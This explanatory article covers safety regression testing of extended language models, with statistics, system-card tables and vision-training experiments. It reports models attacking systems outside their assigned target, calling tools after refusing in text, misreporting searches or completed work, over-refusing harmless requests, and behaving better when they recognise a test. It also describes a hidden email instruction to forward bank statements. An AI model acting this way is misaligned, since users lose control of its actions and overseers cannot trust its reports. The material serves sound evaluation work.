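# Safety regression testing when AI developers extend a released model

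## What changes when a released model is extended

Safety regression testing checks whether an AI model still behaves as safely after a change as it did before. In software engineering, a regression is a fault that a change causes in something that used to work. The testing matters for language models because developers rarely leave them unchanged after release. A chatbot that handled only text at launch may later accept photographs, search the web, remember past conversations or send email for its user, while the safety results from launch cover only what it could do then.

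A released model is one that users can already access and for which the developer has safety results, published or not. An extension gives such a model a new modality (a kind of input or output, such as images or sound), a tool, a source of documents, or a memory, or changes the model's internals. A safety regression occurs when the model shows a safe behaviour less often after the extension than before it.

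### How a model learns to behave safely

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into a prediction of the text that follows. Developers set these weights in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict text from an enormous collection that includes both bread recipes and instructions for fraud, and little in this stage teaches it which to withhold. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good conduct and on scores for its own answers, which shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, guides post-training with a document it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the goal as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in that document. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model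 Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave.

Post-training gives a model a tendency to respond in certain ways to situations that resemble its training examples. The weights contain no list of forbidden acts for the software to look up, so developers run tests to find out how far this tendency extends to other situations. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the safety testing of a model or product. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than three hundred pages long.

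OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for five kinds of safe behaviour. A safe model should refuse harmful requests. It should also avoid over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which testers have to count because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should stay within what its user authorised, which OpenAI tests by having the model encounter a warning that prohibits some action and recording whether it tries to get round the warning. It should resist prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect it against its user's wishes. Finally, it should not deceive. In one test of this, the search tool is broken, and testers check whether the model's final answer discloses the failure.

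Safety tests need a strict definition of refusal because an extension can give a model abilities it lacked before. Suppose someone asks a text-only assistant to send an abusive message, and it replies that it has no means of sending messages. Nothing harmful happens, but the assistant has not refused. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only when the model declines on the ground that the action is harmful or disallowed, and treats a complaint about missing tools as a non-refusal. A developer who uses a looser definition may mistake incapacity for good behaviour, and that incapacity ends when the model is given the tool.

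### What an extension can alter

Some extensions alter the weights. To let a text model process images, a developer usually attaches a component that converts them into the kind of numbers the model already uses for words, then trains the combination on images paired with text. An adapter is a small set of added weights trained for a particular purpose, such as legal drafting, while most of the original weights stay fixed. A merge combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, for instance by averaging them, and needs no further training. The risk in all three is that refusal behavior depends on weights the model also uses for other tasks, so training for a harmless purpose can weaken it without anyone intending or noticing it. With a merge, the original models may each have safety results, but nobody has collected any on the merged model.

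Other extensions change the model's input. Retrieval adds documents to the input before the model answers, and memory adds notes from earlier conversations. Both can add text that the user did not write, which makes prompt injection possible. Image support changes the input as well as the weights. A harmful request can now arrive as words in a photograph, a form that the original safety training may never have included.

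Tools can extend what a model can do as well as what it can read. Nathan Lambert's lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* gives two examples of requests that a model cannot fulfil with its weights alone. It cannot say who is president today, because its knowledge stops at a certain date, though a single search would supply the answer. It also cannot move papers into a folder and name them by date, because that requires acting on the world. A search tool therefore mostly adds input, while a file manager, browser or email account adds actions, and a bad action does harm whether or not anybody reads the model's reply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a product that could browse the web and run code, reports that the company trained the model to ask for confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email, which a model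 that only writes text would not need to do.

Finally, an extension can change how long the model works and how much it does without being asked. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, a model it had released earlier that month. (An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps.) Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and a time-budget setting guides how long it works. During a long job, a user may withdraw approval halfway through, or may approve one task and find that the model has applied that approval to the next.

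Components also interact. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT's memory switched off, because hidden instructions on a web page might have extracted private data from that memory. Without web access, the model would not have encountered those instructions.

### Why the same weights can behave differently

Extending a released model can change its behaviour even if the weights stay the same, because the output also depends on the input, and much of the input does not come from the user. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. When a developer connects a tool, the harness typically adds a description of it to the model's input, often with new instructions about when to use it, even if the user types exactly what a tester typed before release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats evaluating an agent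 as evaluating the harness and the model together. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, also includes the surrounding software in risk assessment.

Training also matters, because it covers some situations and not others. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic concluded that its Claude 4 models had misbehaved in Agentic Misalignment, a test in which the model acts as an agent with tools, largely because of a gap in their training, rather than because some part of it had taught the wrong lesson. The great majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat, but in the agent scenarios the model fell back on patterns from pretraining.

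This is a company's diagnosis of its own product, and it does not show an extension going wrong, because Claude 4 was a new model. The same mechanism would apply to an extension, perhaps more strongly, since a text model given tools after release faces choices that nobody had in mind when assembling its training data. Consistent with this, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that five models often made unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in plain chat, even though their weights were unchanged. A model can even refuse in its text and call the tool anyway, so a tester who reads only the reply will record a success. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced this mismatch between text and action in models with public weights.

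### Lost behaviour and new risk

After extending a model, a developer needs to find out whether any old behaviour has got worse and whether the new component has created a risk that no old test covers. Developers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to both.

Developers find lost behaviour with a regression suite, a maintained set of tests that they rerun after each change and whose results they compare with earlier ones. Anthropic frames the purpose of such tests as a question, "Does the agent still handle all the tasks it used to?", and says the pass rate should stay near 100 per cent. Old tests that every recent model passes are worth keeping for this purpose, because any clear drop is a sign of lost behaviour. They are less useful in system cards because they cannot show progress. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests from its cards for that reason,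 though it also reports retesting GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's refusals) found in earlier rounds of testing.

A developer might release a text assistant that has passed its safety tests and refuses, among other things, to write a threatening letter to a former partner. Without changing the model's weights, the developer might then connect the assistant to users' mailboxes so that it can search, read and send mail.

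The developer first has to rerun the old suite with the mailbox connected. Running it on the bare model would give the same results as before, apart from chance variation, because that model hasn't changed. With the mailbox connected, the assistant has new instructions about being useful with email, and it may respond to the request for the threatening letter by saving one as a draft. The developer can compare this with the earlier result and see that it is a safety regression. The assistant may also become too cautious. If it has been given too many warnings about suspicious messages, it may decline to summarise an ordinary note from a bank.

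Now suppose that every old test comes out as before. A stranger writes to the user, and in the body of the message is a line telling any assistant that reads it to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The old suite has no such test, and had no reason to have one, since the assistant used to read only what the user gave it and could not forward anything. The same goes for the user who asks it to decline a meeting and finds that it has also deleted the correspondence, or who hears that a message went out when the sending had in fact failed. To catch that last failure the tester must look in the outbox. (Anthropic makes the same point with a flight: the agent may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.)

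New tests alone would not be enough either. A developer worried about the stranger's message might add a firm instruction to obey only the mailbox's owner. The assistant then ignores the stranger and passes every new test. But it may now be more likely to write the threatening letter because the owner is asking, and only the old test would reveal that change.

The developer also has to interpret the results differently for lost behaviour and new risks. For lost behaviour, the developer compares results from before and after the extension, allowing for chance. A new risk has no useful baseline. The assistant never forwarded bank statements before the extension, for example, but only because it had no way to forward them. The developer therefore has to decide directly how much failure is tolerable. Some tests fall between the two, such as an instruction to write the threatening letter and send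 it. The developer can compare how the assistant responds to the request with earlier results, but the assistant could not send the letter before. A fair test has to grade both what the assistant writes and what it does with the mailbox.

For dots, OpenAI reran selected tests from the GPT-6 Astra card under longer time budgets and built new ones, including tasks in which permission changes partway through.

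### Extension, new model or routine update

A new model has newly trained weights, and its developer starts the safety assessment again, usually comparing the results with the predecessor's. A routine update adds no component but revises an existing one, such as the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. For example, when Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found some regressions in how the model responded to people talking about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt in its chat service. An update can make a model lose some safe behaviour just as an extension can, so developers can use the same regression suite for both. Updates call for new tests less often, because they seldom give the model anything new to read or do.

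It is not always clear whether a product is a new model or an extension of an old one. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent as "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3", one of its earlier models, and compared it mainly with o3 on the standard safety tests. A user could reasonably have taken the product for o3 with a browser and a terminal attached. Fable and Mythos present the reverse difficulty because they are two names for one set of weights. Fable has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos goes to vetted users with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps that arrangement. No training is needed to get from one to the other, yet a test result in those fields may hold for only one of them.

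For testing, as opposed to legal classification, the label given to a modified model matters less than whether the old results came from the same combination of weights, harness and safeguards that people use now. These can differ even between versions with the same name. OpenAI cautions that the scores for earlier models in its GPT-6 Astra card may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released, so a reader who treats them as launch scores may be using the wrong baseline.

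## How a safety regression test is designed and read

A regression suite gives two results for every test case, one from before the extension and one from after it. A case might be an email with a hidden instruction or a request for a threatening letter. A grader, usually another language model working from a written policy, marks each response safe or unsafe. The developer keeps everything but the extension the same, including the wording of the cases, the grader and the amount of reasoning the model may do.

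### Counting the cases that flip

Let n be the number of test cases, b the number that went from safe to unsafe after the change, and c the number that went from unsafe to safe. The net change in the failure rate is (b − c)/n. The share of newly failed cases, b/n, is worth reporting separately because improvements in other cases can hide it. If 220 of 1,000 cases become unsafe and 200 become safe, the failure rate rises by 2 percentage points. It rises by the same amount if 20 become unsafe and none become safe, but then only 2% of the cases have newly failed, compared with 22% in the first example.

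If n = 1,000, b = 30 and c = 10, the failure rate has risen by 2 percentage points, and 3 per cent of cases have newly failed. Some of this could be chance, since a model usually words its answer differently on each run, and a borderline case can flip even when the model hasn't changed. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 960 cases whose result didn't change. If the extension made no difference, the other 40 should split about evenly, like 40 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then happen about twice in a thousand tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

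A confidence interval gives the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares models on the same questions before and after extra training, gives the usual formula. The standard error is √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n)/n, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the net change. In this example, the interval is a rise of about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

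Pairing each case's results before and after the change can reveal a regression that the totals alone would miss. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases failed before and 70 after, and the developer kept only those totals. The ordinary calculation for two separate samples gives an interval from −0.1 to 4.1 points for the increase, which includes zero, so the regression no longer counts as significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason.

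Now take a smaller suite, with n = 100, b = 3 and c = 1.

| | Large suite | Small suite |
|---|---|---|
| Cases (n) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Safe to unsafe (b) | 30 | 3 |
| Unsafe to safe (c) | 10 | 1 |
| Net rise in failures | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval | 0.8 to 3.2 | −1.9 to 5.9 |
| Probability of a split this uneven by chance | 0.002 | 0.63 |

The rise is the same, but four flips are far too few to distinguish it from luck. With counts this small, the developer should calculate the exact coin-toss probabilities. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this below 25 flips, uses an approximation above that, and reports an interval alongside the test.

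### Why "no significant difference" is weak reassurance

A developer with the 100-case suite could truthfully report no significant difference even though the data are compatible with a rise in failures of nearly 6 points. Smaller suites are more likely to produce this result, so treating it as a pass gives developers a reason to test less.

Drug trials address this problem with a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that will still count as acceptable, because companies often need to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the old one. The developer sets the margin before the test, and the extension passes only if the upper end of the interval is below it. With a margin of 5 points, the extension passes on the large suite even though the regression is real, because the largest plausible rise is 3.2 points. It fails on the small suite, which provides too little evidence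 to rule out a rise of 5.9 points. With a margin of 1 point, it fails on both suites.

A strict margin requires many test cases. If 4 per cent of cases flip by chance and the extension does no harm, a developer needs about 1,500 cases to get a confidence interval that reaches 1 percentage point either side of zero, and about 3,100 for an 80 per cent chance of passing a 1-point margin. Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be, because that is a judgement about harm. Developers have to make that judgement before they see the results, because anyone can find a margin that fits a result they have already seen.

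A model that passes every test case may still fail at a low rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 3/n. After 300 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, and a developer needs 3,000 such cases to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent.

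The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by planting vulnerable systems outside the assigned target in very hard hacking exercises and checking whether the model attacked them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test involves two planted services in one unusual kind of task. More runs of the same exercise would lower 3/n but would not show how Astra behaves in other kinds of task.

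Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) counts a change as significant at a threshold of 0.1 in one set of comparisons, "without correcting for multiple comparisons". If 20 categories are tested and none has really changed, that threshold produces two false alarms on average. If the categories are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 88 per cent. The developer could divide the threshold by the number of categories, but would then miss more real regressions. For safety work, it seems better to keep the original threshold and rerun any flagged category on fresh cases. Apparent improvements need rerunning too, since they can also be false alarms.

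### Reading a real table

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna. A developer that extends a model instead of replacing it would publish the same kind of comparison between the old and new versions. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes a group of tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy.

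| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, so the share of unsafe messages tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression, but also reports that online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity.

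Both results can be right. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that its offline tests are close to a worst case, while its online measurements follow live users and have "wide error bars" because bad responses are very rare and the experiments are fairly small. Suppose the old model gives 3 bad responses in 10,000, the new model gives three times as many, and each model answers 10,000 messages. The experiment would show about 9 bad responses against 3, but a split that uneven would occur about one time in seven even if the models were equally safe. OpenAI does not give the size of the August experiment, so a reader cannot tell how large an increase it would have caught.

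The result of a regression test depends on the baseline. On self-harm, Sol is 6 points better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant but nearly 7 points worse than the June update. The June update is the right baseline because it is the version Sol replaced, though the points Sol lost had been gained only since the original release.

The card gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals or counts of flips for these conversations. If the messages were independent, about 110 from each model would be enough to make the self-harm drop statistically significant, but the true drop could then be anywhere from almost nothing to 13 points. With 1,000 messages from each model, the range would be roughly 4 to 9 points. Messages in the same conversation are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the message count. On emotional reliance, the share of unsafe messages rose from 1.1 to 3.9 per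 cent, which OpenAI describes as largely comparable. That may be fair, but nobody outside the company can judge it without an interval or a margin.

The card also gives extremism scores from a separate test of single responses. OpenAI doesn't state the number of cases, but the scores all fit a suite of 53, since 0.943 is 50 out of 53, 0.925 is 49 and 0.906 is 48. If that is the size, Sol gave two fewer safe responses than the June update, and OpenAI is right that the difference is not significant. But even if no cases turned safe, at least six would have to turn unsafe to reach the usual 0.05 threshold with McNemar's test. That is a drop of 11 points, so finding no significant difference here rules out very little.

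The prompt-injection table also omits the June update, the version being replaced. It has no column for Luna either, although the text describes Luna as on a par with earlier models.

### How suites are built and how they age

Developers increasingly draw their test cases from real use. When its older standard tests became too easy, OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations that its existing models had not handled ideally. It warns that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent those in ordinary traffic.

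Cases chosen this way are better for detecting improvements than regressions. A case that the released model already fails cannot become a newly failed case, so it can add to c but never to b. Choosing cases this way can also make a new model look safer than the released one when it is not. If the released model failed some of the cases by chance, it would do better on a second run, and so would a new model that was no safer. A regression suite therefore needs plenty of cases that the released model handles well, and the developer should rerun the released model alongside the new one instead of reusing its recorded failures.

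Scores on tests of resistance to attack are also hard to compare across models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models, and notes that those earlier models are therefore expected to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, to check that Astra had learned to resist more than the attackers used in its training. OpenAI also ran adaptive attackers that adjust over several turns. In that test the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt, so its score depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in fifteen independent attempts. The score can be compared with an older one only if both attackers were allowed the same number of attempts.

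Graders and categories change too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". It advises readers not to compare scores across system cards in general, because policies, graders and datasets evolve. To make scores comparable, a developer can rerun the old model under the new rules, or at least regrade its stored answers. OpenAI reruns the old model for its tables, but it often uses a version later than the launch version as the baseline, which can hide a slow decline. If a developer compares each update only with the one before and allows a 1-point loss each time, five updates can lower the score by 5 points without failing a test. Keeping the launch version as a second baseline would reveal the decline.

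Even a stable suite needs upkeep. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores nineteen days after publication because a test had been misconfigured. In the same round of changes, it said it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, which gives later models a usable baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update for two related models, keeps the tests of whether a model respects warnings and whether it admits that a search tool is broken. It also includes MentalHealthBench and a test called Blocker Deception, neither of which was in the main text of the Astra card a month earlier. A new test has no earlier results for comparison, so it can catch regressions only from the next change onwards unless the developer also runs it on the old model.

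### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation replaces written test cases with conversations from ordinary use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with the model now in use, removes the last reply, and has the candidate model write a new one. A grader then counts each kind of violation to forecast how often it will occur after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5 series.

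They first tested whether a forecast got the direction of change right. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's suite of challenging prompts, on the same categories, was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. This matters for reading system cards, where tables of results from challenging prompts are the main evidence on disallowed content. Such prompts are still useful for finding rare and severe failures, but small changes in their scores are a poor guide to what users will encounter.

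Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many rates hardly moved. It also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked.

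For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed old GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so that any distortion from the simulation would affect both. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of responses and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. Simulating GPT-5.5 also let OpenAI compare the forecast with that model's known record. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misreporting completed work. OpenAI could not check its pre-release forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

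Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools, because a candidate model that deletes files on a live system does the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original files. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI counted 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can use these published counts to test the difference. Even if no task drew a flag for both models, a 73 to 34 split would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, and any overlap would strengthen the result.

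For an extension, the main limit is that the conversations come from past users, who could not have used a tool that did not yet exist. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of "robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The GPT-5.6 simulation of ChatGPT left out conversations with images or sound. A developer could still replay old conversations with the new tool connected, but mainly to look for behaviour the model has lost.

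### Public suites and auditing tools

Researchers outside the large companies have no such traffic and must rely on public data such as WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9 per cent of the time, which is above chance but too weak to justify a release on its own.

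In 2025 OpenAI tested for jailbreaks by adapting StrongREJECT, a test written by academic researchers, and inserting known jailbreaks into harmful requests. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, its jailbreak tests used its own attacker models instead. For prompt injection, OpenAI used 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, curated from the IPI (indirect prompt injection) Arena run by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI reports an attack success rate, the share of adversarial cases in which the model does what it should not, of 8.5 per cent for Astra over fifteen attempts, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed set like this makes a good regression test because any developer can rerun it, but it becomes less useful as developers train on similar attacks, which is why the held-out attackers matter.

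Auditing tools generate test situations instead of drawing them from a fixed set. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra with a version of Inspect Petri, in which other language models simulate the tools and their responses. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because a change to the instructions can have this much effect, a developer who rewrites the system prompt while adding a tool cannot tell which of the two changed the result. A third run, with the new prompt and no tool, would separate their effects.

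### Whether the score applies to the product

OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on the model without the product's safeguards, such as classifiers that block harmful output. These tests show whether the model itself has become less safe, which a good filter would hide. A developer who adds image support also needs to test the model with its safeguards on, because that is what users will get, and a filter built for text may not catch a harmful request in a photograph.

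In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) made a related case that AI companies should report test results from both before and after mitigation. Most companies then reported only one of the two. Testing before mitigation meant measuring what a model could do without any safety measures, including safety training, whereas OpenAI's bare model has already had that training. In their demonstration with models of the time, GPT-4o scored among the highest on chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons and complied with half of the dangerous requests. o1 had similar knowledge but complied with under 15 per cent. Testing only knowledge or only compliance would not have shown that models with similar knowledge could differ this much in compliance. An extension can change both, for instance when a search tool supplies knowledge that a model lacked.

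The size of a regression can also depend on which safeguards are on. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI tested its models with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a harmful outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent. With it, the rates fell to 8.0 and 3.0 per cent, so the gap between the models shrank from about 15 points to 5. For Astra, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. It made no real difference to Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3 per cent of cases without it and 4.5 per cent with it.

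The same paired test can measure over-refusal, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Here b counts the requests that the model used to answer and now refuses, and the developer sets a separate margin. OpenAI plots the over-refusal score against the score for harmful requests and reports that Astra improved on both. Safeguards can also over-refuse. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before. They also get in the way of legitimate users, so OpenAI lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

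A harder problem is that models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it which came from tests and which from real use. It classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It recognised tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it during the task. In the alignment tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use.

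If the extended model recognises that it is being tested more often than the original did, it may behave better for that reason alone, which would hide a real loss of safety. This could have affected the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer in the full set. This is useful evidence, but the exclusion cannot catch awareness that a model does not write down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness in up to half of its samples from Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

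New tools may make the problem worse, because testers usually connect the model to a simulated mailbox or browser, and the model may notice that it isn't real. Before relying on the test scores, the developer can check how realistic the simulation is by showing a judge pairs of real and simulated sessions and counting how often the judge mistakes the simulated one for the real one. A perfect simulation would score 50 per cent, because the judge could only guess. OpenAI's simulated coding sessions for Astra scored 42.6 per cent.

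## Experiments on adding images and sound

Anyone can download a model with public weights, attach a vision component and run the same safety tests before and after. This lets researchers outside the large companies measure how adding image input affects a model's safety without relying on its developer's account.

### How a language model gets vision

Developers usually enable a language model to process pictures by adding two parts. An image encoder, which is a separately trained network, turns a picture into a series of lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these lists into a form the language model can use. The combined system, called a vision-language model, processes the picture and text as one sequence and generates a text answer.

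Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, follow a published recipe for training a vision language model on images paired with text. They first train only the connecting layer and freeze all other weights, leaving them unchanged. They then train the connecting layer and the language model together on questions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen.

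Earlier systems, such as BLIP-2 (2023), kept the language model's weights frozen throughout training. Given only text, a frozen model does the same calculation as before vision was added, so its earlier text results still hold. The earlier tests included no images, so they don't cover how the model responds to them. However, frozen models were weaker at tasks that combine images and text, so developers began updating the language weights too. After such an update, developers can't assume that any earlier text result still holds, even for requests unrelated to images.

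### The Llama-2 experiment

Lee and colleagues added vision to Llama-2 Chat 7B, a 2023 chat model from Meta that already had extensive safety training. To test whether adding vision itself weakens safety, they first removed any training example if a safety classifier flagged its text or a detector flagged its image as explicit.

They tested the result on harmful text prompts, some plain and some disguised, and on harmful requests involving images. The attack success rate on text rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent, although the filters had flagged nothing harmful in the remaining data. On the image tests, the rate was 96.2 per cent. The model's average on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and languages stayed at 51.4, so a developer who reran only capability tests would have seen no regression.

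To repair the damage, they used VLGuard, a safety training set that includes images. They mixed it into the vision training for one model and trained another on it in a separate stage after the vision training. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is the average score on three tests of image understanding.

| Version of Llama-2 Chat 7B | Text attacks that succeed | Image attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Image understanding |
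|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vision | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| With vision | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64 |
| Safety data mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64 |
| Safety training afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42 |
| Merge | 0.3 | 0.7 | not given | 62 |

A developer who tested only image attacks would have judged either repair a success. Mixing in the safety data nearly eliminated successful image attacks, but text attacks still succeeded more than four times as often as before vision was added. The 3.1 per cent figure is also an average. The attack success rate was still 39.5 per cent on SIUO, a test in which a harmless picture and a harmless request become dangerous together.

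Safety training afterwards fixed the model's vulnerability to both kinds of attack, but the model then refused 73.2 per cent of harmless prompts. That is far more than the 19.6 per cent refused by the unrepaired vision model, but only slightly more than the 68.0 per cent refused by the original model. The loss of image understanding came almost entirely from one test, MME, where the score fell from 61 to 2. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. The model was probably refusing, or answering in a form the scorer did not accept.

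Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, produced a similar trade-off in Tulu-2, a model with the same architecture. Text-only preference data cut the success rate of text attacks from 64.7 to 40.9 per cent, but that of image attacks only from 95.4 to 90.8 per cent. Data that included images cut the rates to 19.5 per cent for text attacks and 14.0 per cent for image attacks, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 14.4 to 42.0 per cent.

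Lee and colleagues recommend merging two models. They averaged the weights of the model with later safety training and a version with extra training on image conversations, in the proportion 0.4 to 0.6. The merged model kept the low attack rates and recovered nearly all the image understanding. But they chose the proportion using the same tests on which they report success, which biases the result upward, and the score they maximised left out refusals of harmless prompts. They do report those refusals for a repeat of the experiment on Vicuna 7B, another chat model. There the merged model refused 31.1 per cent of harmless prompts, close to the original's 27.3, but scored 49 on image understanding, compared with 61 for the unrepaired vision model. Merging looks like the best of these repairs, despite the loss of image understanding on Vicuna.

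### Altered layers or unfamiliar inputs

Lee and colleagues suspect that vision training disturbs particular layers of the language model. Each layer passes a set of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2 Chat as important for recognising and refusing malicious requests. On the same harmful questions, the hidden states in those layers were considerably different after vision training, although later layers changed even more.

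A better test was to freeze some layers and train the rest. With every layer trained, text attacks in this set of runs succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time. Freezing layers 6 to 14 reduced this to 41.3 per cent, while freezing the layers before or after them increased it slightly. So layers 6 to 14 seem to matter, but freezing them prevented only about a third of the damage to text safety, and image attacks still succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time.

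Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, propose a different cause, which is that an image moves the model's hidden states into a region that its text-based safety training never covered. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision model built on Vicuna, malicious questions that it could answer without looking at the accompanying picture. It gave unsafe answers to 61.5 per cent of them with the picture, 56.9 per cent with a blank image and 1.9 per cent with no image. The weights were the same each time, so altered weights alone cannot explain the gap.

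They then tried to undo the shift while the model was running. If h is the hidden state for a question with its picture, the corrected state is

h + α(h_text − h_blank),

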